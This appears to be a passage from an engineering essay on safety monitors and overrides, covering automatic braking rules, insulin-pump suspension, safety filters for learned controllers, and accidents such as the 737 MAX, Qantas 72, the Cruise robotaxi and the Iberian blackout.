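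PARTS could tell whether a car left the factory with the system but not whether it was switched on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had switched it off, these figures understate how well it works when on, but they are still the right ones for judging the effect of fitting it. They also count only crashes in which the equipped car hit the one in front. The 49.1 percent figure therefore excludes crashes in which an equipped car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

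Nobody has good figures for how often false braking happens. In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded an investigation into false braking in nearly 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords. NHTSA (2024) listed 1,294 reports and linked 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents to the alleged defect. That is roughly one report for every 2,300 vehicles, but most drivers never report a false alarm, and some of those who did may have misjudged a real hazard.

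The uncertainty matters because the United States is trying to make these systems more capable. A rule issued in May 2024 requires new cars to avoid touching a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, and to avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It also includes two tests for false activation, one in which the car drives over a steel plate and one in which it drives between parked cars. The rule bars manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off.

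Carmakers objected that an automatic emergency braking system sensitive enough to pass NHTSA's tests would brake unnecessarily more often. Their trade group simulated one test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, and found the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a driver following behind could react. Volkswagen and Toyota asked the regulator to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA called these concerns largely speculative and refused the request in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

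NHTSA had no data to estimate how the rule would change the rate of false braking, so its analysis assumed no change. It argued that since the benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, extra false alarms were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits. They would have to cancel about 94 percent of the benefits. But this compares the rule with having no rule, rather than with a looser one that allows low-speed contact in the pedestrian tests. NHTSA estimated that allowing such contact would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death a year, which amounts to 4.9 percent of the pedestrian benefits. If the no-contact requirement causes enough extra false braking to cancel that 4.9 percent, the looser standard is better for pedestrian braking. Neither the carmakers nor NHTSA showed whether it would.

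Two false-activation tests can't settle the matter either, because a system that brakes falsely once in 10,000 kilometres will almost certainly pass both. NHTSA acknowledged that the tests were not comprehensive and said it would handle other cases through defect investigations, which have already led to recalls. This seems a sensible way to find faults that no test anticipates, but it works only after drivers have experienced them.

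The rule may not take effect for years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, has asked a federal appeals court to review it. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how the litigation and a regulatory freeze created uncertainty for manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is not yet final, despite the title of the agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

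In 2024 NHTSA pointed to rapid improvement. For example, the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run of a 43 mph test had risen from 10 to 56 percent in one year. The agency now says the technology has not progressed as much as expected. In its early tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking, which suggests it no longer considers the concern speculative. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a coalition of safety groups called the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

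Most new cars have some form of the system anyway. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from a research institute that US insurers fund, announced that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge from 2016. A system could qualify under the pledge by cutting the car's speed by only 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph. The crash reductions that PARTS measured therefore came from cars that didn't have to meet the new standard, and they can't be used to estimate the benefits or drawbacks of the extra sensitivity.

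### Insulin pumps that suspend delivery

Randomised trials of insulin pumps measured both the benefit of a monitor and the loss in performance under comparable conditions. Like the simulated artificial pancreas described earlier, some real pumps stop delivering insulin to prevent dangerously low blood glucose, a particular risk during sleep, based on readings from a sensor under the skin.

Bergenstal and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, randomly assigned 247 people with glucose sensors to use insulin pumps with or without automatic suspension for three months. The monitor's authority was limited, since it could suspend delivery for at most two hours. People with the feature had 1.5 nighttime episodes of low glucose a week, compared with 2.2 for the others. The group without it had four severe episodes and the group with it had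 none, although numbers this small could be due to chance.

Withholding insulin risks high glucose, but the results of a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months changed by about the same amount in both groups. When the pump stayed off for the full two hours at night, the average reading afterwards was about 93 milligrams per decilitre, which is normal. The researchers had selected people prone to low glucose at night, so the benefit would probably be smaller for others.

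A monitor that predicts low glucose can prevent more episodes, but it will also suspend insulin on some nights when glucose would not have fallen too far. *A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes* (Maahs et al., 2014) tested one on 45 people over 1,912 nights. The system turned predictive suspension on or off at random each night, so each person served as their own comparison. Readings of 60 or below occurred on 21 percent of nights with predictive suspension and 33 percent without it. However, morning glucose was above 180 after 27 percent of nights with it and 21 percent without it.

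For every 100 nights, 12 fewer had a dangerously low reading and 6 more ended with a high one. That is a good trade, because low blood sugar can cause a seizure within hours, while one moderately high morning does little harm. Ketosis, the more serious risk of going without insulin, was present on fewer than 1 percent of mornings either way. The pump's backup action, like the elevator door's, is mild and easy to reverse, so designers can let the pump intervene on fairly weak evidence. The trials are not evidence that a monitor that brakes a car hard would work out as well.

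### Can a filter cost a learned controller nothing?

In the field examples, the driver or controller doesn't necessarily adapt to the monitor, but a learned controller can train with the monitor in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that under certain conditions such a controller eventually performs as well as any safe controller could.

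The result assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could take the machine out of the largest possible safe set and passes every other action unchanged. A controller that never attempts a dangerous action would behave the same with or without this filter, so the best safe behaviour is still available to a controller training behind it. Whatever the controller learns, only safe actions reach the machine, so the best performance possible with the filter equals the best possible for a safe controller.

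The theorem also assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that the rules governing the machine and its surroundings do not change, and that the rewards are bounded. The learning method must converge on ordinary problems of this type, and the same filter must stay in place after training.

The hardest condition for overriding without losing performance is that the safety filter be perfect. Suppose a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared but its filter assumes 4. Whenever the car has to stop from 20 metres per second, the filter makes it start braking 50 metres away instead of 33.3, which adds 0.83 seconds. Training the controller cannot recover that time, because the filter blocks the faster stop.

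The theorem also rules out any action with even a tiny probability of leading to failure, which in traffic causes the freezing robot problem again. Oh and colleagues consider machines whose disturbances are unknown but bounded, so engineers must again decide in advance which disturbances to leave out.

The theorem also compares the filtered controller only with other safe controllers. If a filter ruled out brisk driving in the earlier delivery example, each brisk trip would take ten seconds longer, but that delay would not count as a loss under the theorem. Excluding it is reasonable if the safety limit is right. The result shows only that filtering need not reduce performance more than the limit already does.

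Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter, which simulated a recovery before allowing each action, had no violations in five training runs on each task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of the safe set and allowed some violations, though fewer than the two unfiltered methods. Controllers trained with either filter eventually performed at least as well as those trained without one, and the recovery-simulating filter also made learning considerably faster on the circle task. Ordinary training on that task loses time to the many crashes caused by driving fast near the wall, which the filter prevented.

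The setup of the comparison somewhat favoured filtering. One unfiltered method ended each run at the first violation, so its violations also reduced its reward. The robot could make itself safe simply by stopping, and the filter could predict the robot's movements with the simulator itself, neither of which is possible with an aircraft.

Training a controller with its safety filter seems to matter a great deal. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports that a controller unaware of its filter may keep attempting blocked actions, which makes the machine oscillate. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2025) found that including the filter in training improved performance compared with adding it afterwards. But the controller may come to rely on the filter.

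A monitor can even improve performance by allowing engineers to use a less cautious primary controller. In simulations by Mehmood and colleagues, four F-16s flew more directly with a monitor than under the cautious collision-avoidance system alone. A monitor's effect on performance therefore depends on what engineers would have used without it. If the alternative is a slow controller that they can verify, the monitor may be a net gain.

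### Returning control sooner

The length of an intervention can matter more than the number of interventions. Suppose a car averages 50 km/h under its primary controller and 20 km/h under its backup, and has a false alarm 25 km from its destination. If the backup stays in control, the rest of the journey takes 75 minutes instead of 30. If the primary controller regains control after one minute, the delay is 36 seconds.

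Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, point out that many simplex designs never switch back from the backup controller, though some do once the machine is stable. They built a method for self-driving cars that decides when to switch in each direction. Switching to the backup has to be quick, so the method compares only the immediate prospects of each controller. Switching back is less urgent because the car is already under its safer controller, so the method can take time to simulate many possible futures, including changes in weather, traffic and road layout. If conditions change during the calculation, it starts again.

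Each controller gets a score that rises with its expected speed and falls with its likelihood of collision. For a switch back, the method also subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of switches so far, to stop the car from alternating between controllers. Luo and colleagues don't apply the penalty to switches towards safety, because it would make a car that had already switched several times slower to respond to danger.

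In driving simulations with various weather conditions and component failures, Luo and colleagues report fewer collisions and higher performance than existing methods. However, speed also affects the monitor's decision to switch to the backup controller. Suppose the primary controller scores 0.8 for speed and the backup 0.4, and the designers subtract 10 times the likelihood of collision from each score. If the backup has a 1 percent likelihood of collision, its total is 0.3, so the car stays with the primary controller until that controller's likelihood of collision reaches 5 percent. The monitor is therefore weighing safety against performance, using likelihoods that come from a neural network. Designers can add verified conditions that force the switch, and a dangerous machine would need them. With them, planning the return to the primary controller is a fairly safe way to recover performance,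 since after a mistaken return the monitor only has to intervene again.

Jäger and colleagues, whose delivery robot had two backup controllers, shortened interventions in another way. Engineers usually calculate one safe set that holds in all conditions, which makes the monitor switch too early in most of them. Jäger and colleagues instead calculated many smaller regions in advance, each for a range of conditions, such as how sharply the path curves. While the robot drives, the monitor combines the regions that apply at that moment. Changing to the faster backup controller also shortens the recovery, but each controller must run for a minimum time because switching too quickly between two stable controllers can make a machine unstable.

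Similarly, the car heading for the wall at 20 metres per second would not always have to allow for rain if its monitor could detect when the road was dry. But if the monitor misclassified a wet road as dry and did not brake until the car was 33.3 metres away, the car would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second.

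## When an intervention causes the harm

Most unnecessary overrides only waste time, but some have injured or killed people. In several well-documented cases, a protective system acted on a false reading or responded in a way that suited most emergencies but not that one. In others, each system worked as its designers intended, but many systems acting at once caused harm.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high. MCAS worked much like a safety monitor, checking the aircraft's state against a threshold and moving a control surface without any action by the pilots. The US aviation regulator,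 the FAA (2020), describes it as a stability aid, so it was not strictly a safety monitor.

On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave an angle of attack about 21 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side of the nose. MCAS used only the faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. The pilots raised it with a trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on one false reading, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 people.

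MCAS had an authority limit, but it applied to each command rather than to the total movement. One command could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the pilots reversed only 1 degree after each command, three commands would leave the stabiliser 4.5 degrees out of position. The FAA found that repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

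Pilots could also interrupt MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's motor. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash had done so and continued to their destination. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could cope, and after the first crash it ordered airlines to follow a revised procedure but did not ground the fleet. The Ethiopian crew switched the motor off, but they were flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

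Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' list of contributing factors. These include the difficulty of managing multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls at once, and the previous crew's failure to record in the maintenance log that they had used the emergency procedure. An off switch is therefore weak protection if the crew has to diagnose the fault first, or if the aircraft may be beyond recovery by the time they use it.

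Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS from acting if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The Ethiopian aircraft's sensors differed by about 59 degrees, so even a crude comparison would have caught both faults. Comparing two sensors cannot identify the faulty one, but MCAS can turn off when they disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and using the trim switch no longer resets it. It also has to stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. This is the simplex check in reverse, because the software has to leave the pilots able to recover from its intervention. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure after a stabiliser failure.

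### Qantas Flight 72

Comparing sensors can also fail to catch false data. The Airbus A330 has three units that supply its flight computers with angle of attack and other data. On 7 October 2008, one of them began sending false values on a Qantas flight cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. Two minutes later, the computers responded to an apparently dangerous angle of attack by pitching the aircraft sharply down, and most of the people who weren't wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, found that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

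The computers normally averaged the angles of attack from the first two units and used the third as a check. If either of the first two values suddenly deviated, the computers used a stored value instead for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out single false spikes and most patterns of several spikes. But if another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers could accept it as real.

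The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond, according to the ATSB. It dropped 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in total before he recovered from the descent. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, less severely.

No pilot could have diagnosed the fault and switched off the protection within two seconds. Being able to interrupt the monitor helps when a fault persists, as on the 737 MAX, but only limits on how far and how fast the monitor can move the controls are effective against a brief fault.

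After the second pitch-down, faults in several flight computers switched the controls to a simpler mode without the full protection. The faulty unit kept sending bad data, but the aircraft did not pitch down again. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm, and the unit's manufacturer made the unit better at detecting the fault.

Withdrawing protection when the data look unreliable can also be dangerous. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the flight controls reverted to a mode without stall protection. The pilots pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. A monitor with doubtful inputs may cause harm whether or not it intervenes, so designers have to decide which mistake the people or systems left in control could recover from.

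### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) filed with California's regulators, concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The car's automatic response to the collision then injured her further.

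Cruise had programmed its cars to either stay in place or pull over out of traffic after a collision, depending on factors such as where the impact occurred. The pedestrian was lying on the road, and just before impact the laser sensors used for this decision could detect only her raised leg. The software wrongly registered a side impact and selected the pull-over response. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath.

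The car didn't need to move because it was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map kept the software from recognising this. One of its side cameras had a view of the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction requiring an immediate stop.

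Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered software on 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise said the car would have stayed still with its updated software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the US investigation after the recall. By then, Cruise had gone out of business.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because other vehicles may hit a car that stops in traffic. But if staying put has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and driving off with someone under the car almost always causes one, then moving is better only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. When a car has just hit an object that its software can't locate, the software can hardly put the chance that low, so the car should stay still.

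### Putting fallback states in order

Cruise's cars had five ordered responses to malfunctions, according to the Exponent analysis. The response a car used depended on how much of its driving system still worked.

| Level | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full driving ability, with a harmless fault | Finish the shift, then get serviced |
| 2 | Driving, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to the depot |
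| 3 | Enough to reach the roadside | Pull over and park |
| 4 | The backup driving system | Slow gradually, steer clear of places such as intersections, and stop |
| 5 | No primary driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

An ordered list like this is better than a single fallback state. If every fault triggered an emergency stop, a minor sensor problem could leave a car stationary on a fast road. A car that pulled over for every fault would try to cross a lane even when it could no longer steer reliably. Each response on the list needs less working equipment than the one before, so the car can move to a simpler response if more equipment fails.

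However, a list based only on what the car can still do would not have protected the pedestrian, because the car could drive well enough to pull over and the danger was in its surroundings. Designers therefore also need to state what must be true outside the machine before it may use each response. Before pulling over, for example, the car would have to confirm that nobody is under it or in its way. If it cannot confirm this, it should use a response that does not require it, in this case staying still.

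### Robots that fall when they stop

For a two-legged robot, even stopping can be dangerous. Industrial machines have long used emergency stops that either cut the power immediately or bring the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. A robot arm on a fixed base has brakes that hold it in place without power, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall.

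Suppose the robot is 1.75 metres tall and topples like a rigid pole. The top of a falling pole of height L reaches the ground at a speed of √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Here that is

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.75) = 7.2 metres per second

or about 26 km/h. A real robot's joints would bend, which would change the speed, but someone standing next to it could still be badly hurt.

The robot could instead sit or kneel before the power goes off. If this takes two seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres while it sits. The robot could hit anyone within 1.75 metres if it fell, so it has to start sitting when the person is still about 5 metres away. In a busy warehouse, people would come that close so often that the robot would spend much of the day sitting.

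Sitting down also requires working motors, sensors and balance software, any of which may have caused the emergency. The robot could be programmed to stand still if it can balance reliably, sit if it can't but can still sit safely, and otherwise crouch to shorten the fall before cutting the power. Its operators would still have to keep people out of the area where it could fall, because the last response would not protect anyone there.

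Existing rules for industrial robots mostly rely on a machine staying where it is when it loses power. In 2025, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for legged or wheeled industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Such a standard has to treat loss of balance as a separate hazard and cannot rely on removing power to make the robot safe.

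### Hundreds of cars asking for help

A fallback state that is safe for one machine can cause trouble when many machines enter it together. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped before intersections and others stopped in the middle of them, forcing other drivers to swerve.

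Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the requests arrived faster than the company could answer them. Waymo said in a filing with California's regulators that 829 of its vehicles had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

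To see how such a backlog can build up, suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute, and after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait another ten minutes, and in that time it may block cars behind it that then need help too.

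Each request may have been reasonable, since a car should not act on a low-confidence decision. But the design depended on few cars making requests at once, and a power cut caused the same problem across the city. At a hearing covered in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but the company did not say how many cars had stalled. The public account of the incident therefore depends heavily on Waymo.

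During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, and returned cars to its depots in waves. It then announced a software update to help cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", reports Smart Cities Dive. The update gives the cars information about power cuts, so they should ask staff for confirmation less often. But this also removes some human checks when pedestrians and other drivers may be behaving unpredictably. Waymo could instead limit how many cars enter an affected area, which would keep the checks but leave more people without a ride.

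### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that a cascade of excessive voltage caused the blackout, the first known blackout of this kind in Europe.

Power plants have protective relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high, because high voltage can destroy their equipment. But many of the plants running that day were also holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. When a relay disconnected one of these plants, it protected that plant's equipment but raised the voltage on the rest of the grid.

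The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected plants producing 355 megawatts. About 20 seconds later, plants near Badajoz producing roughly 730 megawatts disconnected. Within about another second and a half, the grid lost roughly 930 megawatts more across several provinces. The whole system had collapsed by 12:33:24.

The trip near Granada shows why protection settings matter. The relay responded to high voltage on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side. The panel put the voltage at about 418 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt side, where the transformer joined the main transmission grid. That was well below the Spanish operating limit of 435 kilovolts. The relay may have measured the voltage on its side correctly, but it disconnected a large block of generation while the grid voltage was still within limits.

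Spain's government concluded in June 2025 that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. In its final report in 2026, the European panel attributed the blackout to a combination of oscillations, weak control of voltage and reactive power, and rapid disconnections, not to the relays alone.

Suppose five power plants have relays that trip at 436, 437, 438, 439 and 440 kilovolts, and each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 1.5 kilovolts. If a disturbance pushes the voltage to 436, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 437.5. The second then disconnects, raising it to 439, which trips the third and fourth. That raises the voltage to 442, and the last plant disconnects too. If all five relays were set to trip at 440, the same disturbance would not disconnect any of the plants.

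Another automatic defence probably made matters worse. As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and relays began cutting off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Disconnecting customers is the right response to low frequency, but it leaves power lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

### Rules for staying connected

Grid operators limit the authority of protective relays through ride-through rules, which set how far voltage or frequency may move from normal, and for how long, before a plant may disconnect. Under the European Union's 2016 code, for example, large new plants on Spain's 400-kilovolt network must tolerate up to 440 kilovolts for at least 20 minutes. Plants in continental Europe must stay connected indefinitely while frequency is between 49 and 51 hertz.

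The voltage limits apply where a plant connects to the grid, but a relay may measure the voltage elsewhere in the plant, where it can be higher, so engineers must check the settings of every relay between the generator and the grid. The code also exempts most plants built before it took effect.

Ride-through rules can also protect against false readings. In August 2016, a wildfire in California caused faults on transmission lines, and the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power. Equipment responsible for about 700 megawatts of that loss disconnected because the distorted voltage made the frequency appear to drop below 57 hertz, although it never fell below 59.8. The remedy was to add a delay before disconnecting, which works because a brief measurement error passes before low frequency can do damage.

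A uniform safety rule can create a new danger. German rules once required rooftop solar systems to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This made little difference while there were few of them. By 2011, about 9,000 megawatts could have disconnected at once, three times the reserve that continental Europe kept for sudden losses. Germany had to change the settings on about 315,000 installations so they would not all disconnect together.

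Spreading out the thresholds worked in Germany because disconnecting generators lowers a frequency that is too high, so a few disconnections may be enough and the other plants can stay on. In the Iberian example, each disconnection raised the voltage further, so spreading out the thresholds helped the cascade continue. Whoever coordinates the relays has to know whether one intervention makes the next more or less likely, and the owner of a single plant usually can't tell.

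### Would a verified monitor have done better?

Supporters of final authority can reply that none of these systems was the kind of monitor they mean, which is largely right for MCAS. Engineers could not have produced a simplex proof for software that relied on one sensor and could repeat its command indefinitely. Attempting the proof would probably have exposed both problems, so the crashes are a reason to demand verification.

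It is less clear whether a proof would have prevented the Cruise accident. A proof that pulling over was safe would have had to assume that the car knew where the pedestrian was, and writing this assumption down might have led someone to ask what would happen if it were false. But if engineers had instead proved that the software chose the correct response to every type of collision, the car would still have dragged her, because it registered the wrong type.

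Flight 72 is harder for supporters of verification to dismiss. Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations did not reveal the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so the failure rate was within the limit that certification rules set for that severity. A mathematical proof might have done better. If engineers had assumed that one unit could send any sequence of values, an automated search could probably have found the pattern of spikes 1.2 seconds apart. But the ATSB found that the design process had not fully considered frequent spikes, and a proof that allowed for only one spike at a time would have succeeded without preventing the pitch-down.

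Verifying each monitor separately would have helped least in the Spanish blackout. A relay can measure voltage correctly, disconnect at the right threshold and protect its plant every time, and still contribute to a blackout. Its proof covers only the plant's equipment, not the grid that customers depend on. A proof for the whole grid would need a model of thousands of plants and their settings, and would no longer be simple. The blackout therefore counts against giving final authority even to verified monitors when each protects only its own part of a shared system.

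These cases are also a biased sample, because investigators look much more closely at accidents that protection caused than at accidents it prevented. The false activation on the Qantas flight killed nobody. If the same protection has prevented even one fatal stall across the A330 and A340 fleets, it has probably done more good than harm.

Limiting a monitor's authority also weakens its response to real danger. If Airbus had restricted how sharply the computers could lower the nose, fewer of the Qantas passengers would have hit the ceiling, but recovery from an actual stall would have been slower. One compromise is to allow the full response only when the sensors have agreed for some time, and a gentler one otherwise.

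## Is the monitor really independent?

The case for giving the monitor final authority depends on the monitor still working when the controller fails. In the earlier calculation, the controller issued a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the monitor missed one in 100,000 of those commands, so one got through every billion hours. If one in 1,000 of the dangerous commands comes from a fault that also disables the monitor, such as a broken sensor that both systems use, one gets through about every 10 million hours. That is a hundred times as often, and improving the monitor's software won't help.

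### Shared causes

Process engineers estimate this effect with the beta factor, the fraction of failures that disable every redundant part at once. Take the two pressure sensors from the earlier example, either of which could shut down a reactor. Each fails dangerously 0.02 times a year, and technicians test them yearly. If 5 percent of failures disable both, shared failures happen 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 times a year. Each lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the shared part of the chance of failing on demand is

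0.001 / 2 = 0.0005

This is nearly four times the 0.00013 from separate failures. The table adds the shared part to three arrangements, assuming that a shared cause disables all the sensors.

| Sensors needed to trip | Separate failures | Shared causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.00013 | 0.0005 | 0.00063 |
| Any two of three | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| Any one of three | 0.000002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

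Adding a third sensor, so that any one of three can trip the shutdown, makes separate failures about 67 times less likely to defeat it, but it lowers the total chance that the shutdown fails by only a fifth. This result depends mainly on the assumption that 5 percent of sensor failures affect all the sensors at once. Few plants have enough failures to measure this share, called the beta factor. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, provides a scoring method for estimating it, which gives sensors a value between 1 and 10 percent.

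Using different equipment helps more than adding copies. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) points out that identical copies share any mistake in their algorithm, and gives satellite and inertial navigation as an example of two different ways to do the same job. But different designs can still fail together. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

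### Detecting an obstacle without recognising it

A monitor that limits an aircraft's bank angle needs only a sensor reading, but one that keeps a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them first. If it relies on the controller's learned vision system, neither the monitor nor the controller will respond to a pedestrian that the system misses. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly argues that a planner can share an error with the learned model it uses to predict the effects of its actions, so a separate check on the commands is important.

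Bansal and colleagues reduce the problem by having the monitor detect only whether something is there, not what it is. Their design, later called Perception Simplex, adds a conventional algorithm that groups points from a laser scanner into objects. They can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If the learned software misses an obstacle that the algorithm finds in the car's way, the monitor stops the car.

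The formula also gives a maximum safe speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.3 metres. The algorithm is then certain to detect a 1-metre-tall obstacle from 70 metres away, but a half-metre-tall obstacle from only 20 metres. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car can stop for the taller obstacle from about 94 km/h and for the shorter one from about 46 km/h. Detection of an obstacle less than 30 centimetres tall is not guaranteed at any distance.

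The changing classifications in the Tempe crash would not have affected this check. But its guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the woman in Tempe was crossing the road.

*Synergistic Simplex* reports simulator tests of this design and a less cautious successor. To imitate a failure of the learned software, the researchers recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs with the learned software alone and stopped in time in all ten with Perception Simplex. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car still often stopped with Perception Simplex and completed only one run in ten.

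The new design lets the monitor use the learned software's lane detection. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for obstacles in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. The car completed seven runs in ten when the obstacle was in the next lane. The researchers ended a run as soon as the car stopped, so a needless stop would be less of a setback for a real car than in these tests.

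The monitor can also report the obstacle to the planner and request a new plan before overriding. In a separate test of this, in another simulator and with an obstacle in the car's lane, the car reached its destination in 29 of 39 runs.

Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified software. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes an exception for outputs that neither feed into the function being checked nor depend on it. Lane detection qualifies because the obstacle detector does not use it. The researchers prove that if only the obstacle detector fails, the monitor still prevents the collision.

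When obstacle detection and lane detection both fail, the new design is riskier than the older Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an accident 30 percent of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90 percent of the time without a monitor, and a lane fault misleads the monitor half the time. The chance of an accident when both functions fail is then 30 percent with Perception Simplex, about 62 percent with the new design, and 93 percent with no monitor. The paper calls the added risk marginal, but that depends on how often the two functions fail together.

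Lane detection and obstacle detection may fail together more often than the word "independent" suggests. In the tests, a single neural network did both, using the same camera and laser data. Neither output feeds into the other, so they count as independent under the paper's definition, but a fault early in the network could corrupt both. The tests don't address this because the researchers assumed that lane detection and all the sensors worked correctly. They also ran the main tests in clear daylight without other traffic.

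### Situations that look the same

Even a perfectly separate monitor is limited by its sensors. Suppose a car approaches a low shape in the road that could be an empty cardboard box or a concrete block. Driving on is safe in one case and not in the other. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved that any monitor in this position must satisfy

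α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance that it wrongly allows the car to drive on when the object is a block, and β is the chance that it wrongly prevents this when the object is a box. The third quantity, δ, measures how well the available observations distinguish the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look alike.

If δ is 0, the sensors can't distinguish a block from an empty box. A monitor that may let the car hit a block at most 1 percent of the time must then also stop the car for at least 99 percent of empty boxes. If better sensors raise δ to 0.6, the monitor must still stop the car for at least 39 percent of them. A second monitor reading the same sensors would face the same limit, even if its code were completely different.

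The car can still stay safe by steering around the object, which works in both cases, or by using its fallback. Its operators can also keep it on roads where such objects cannot appear. But if the monitor has to decide whether to drive on, better software can't supply information that the sensors lack.

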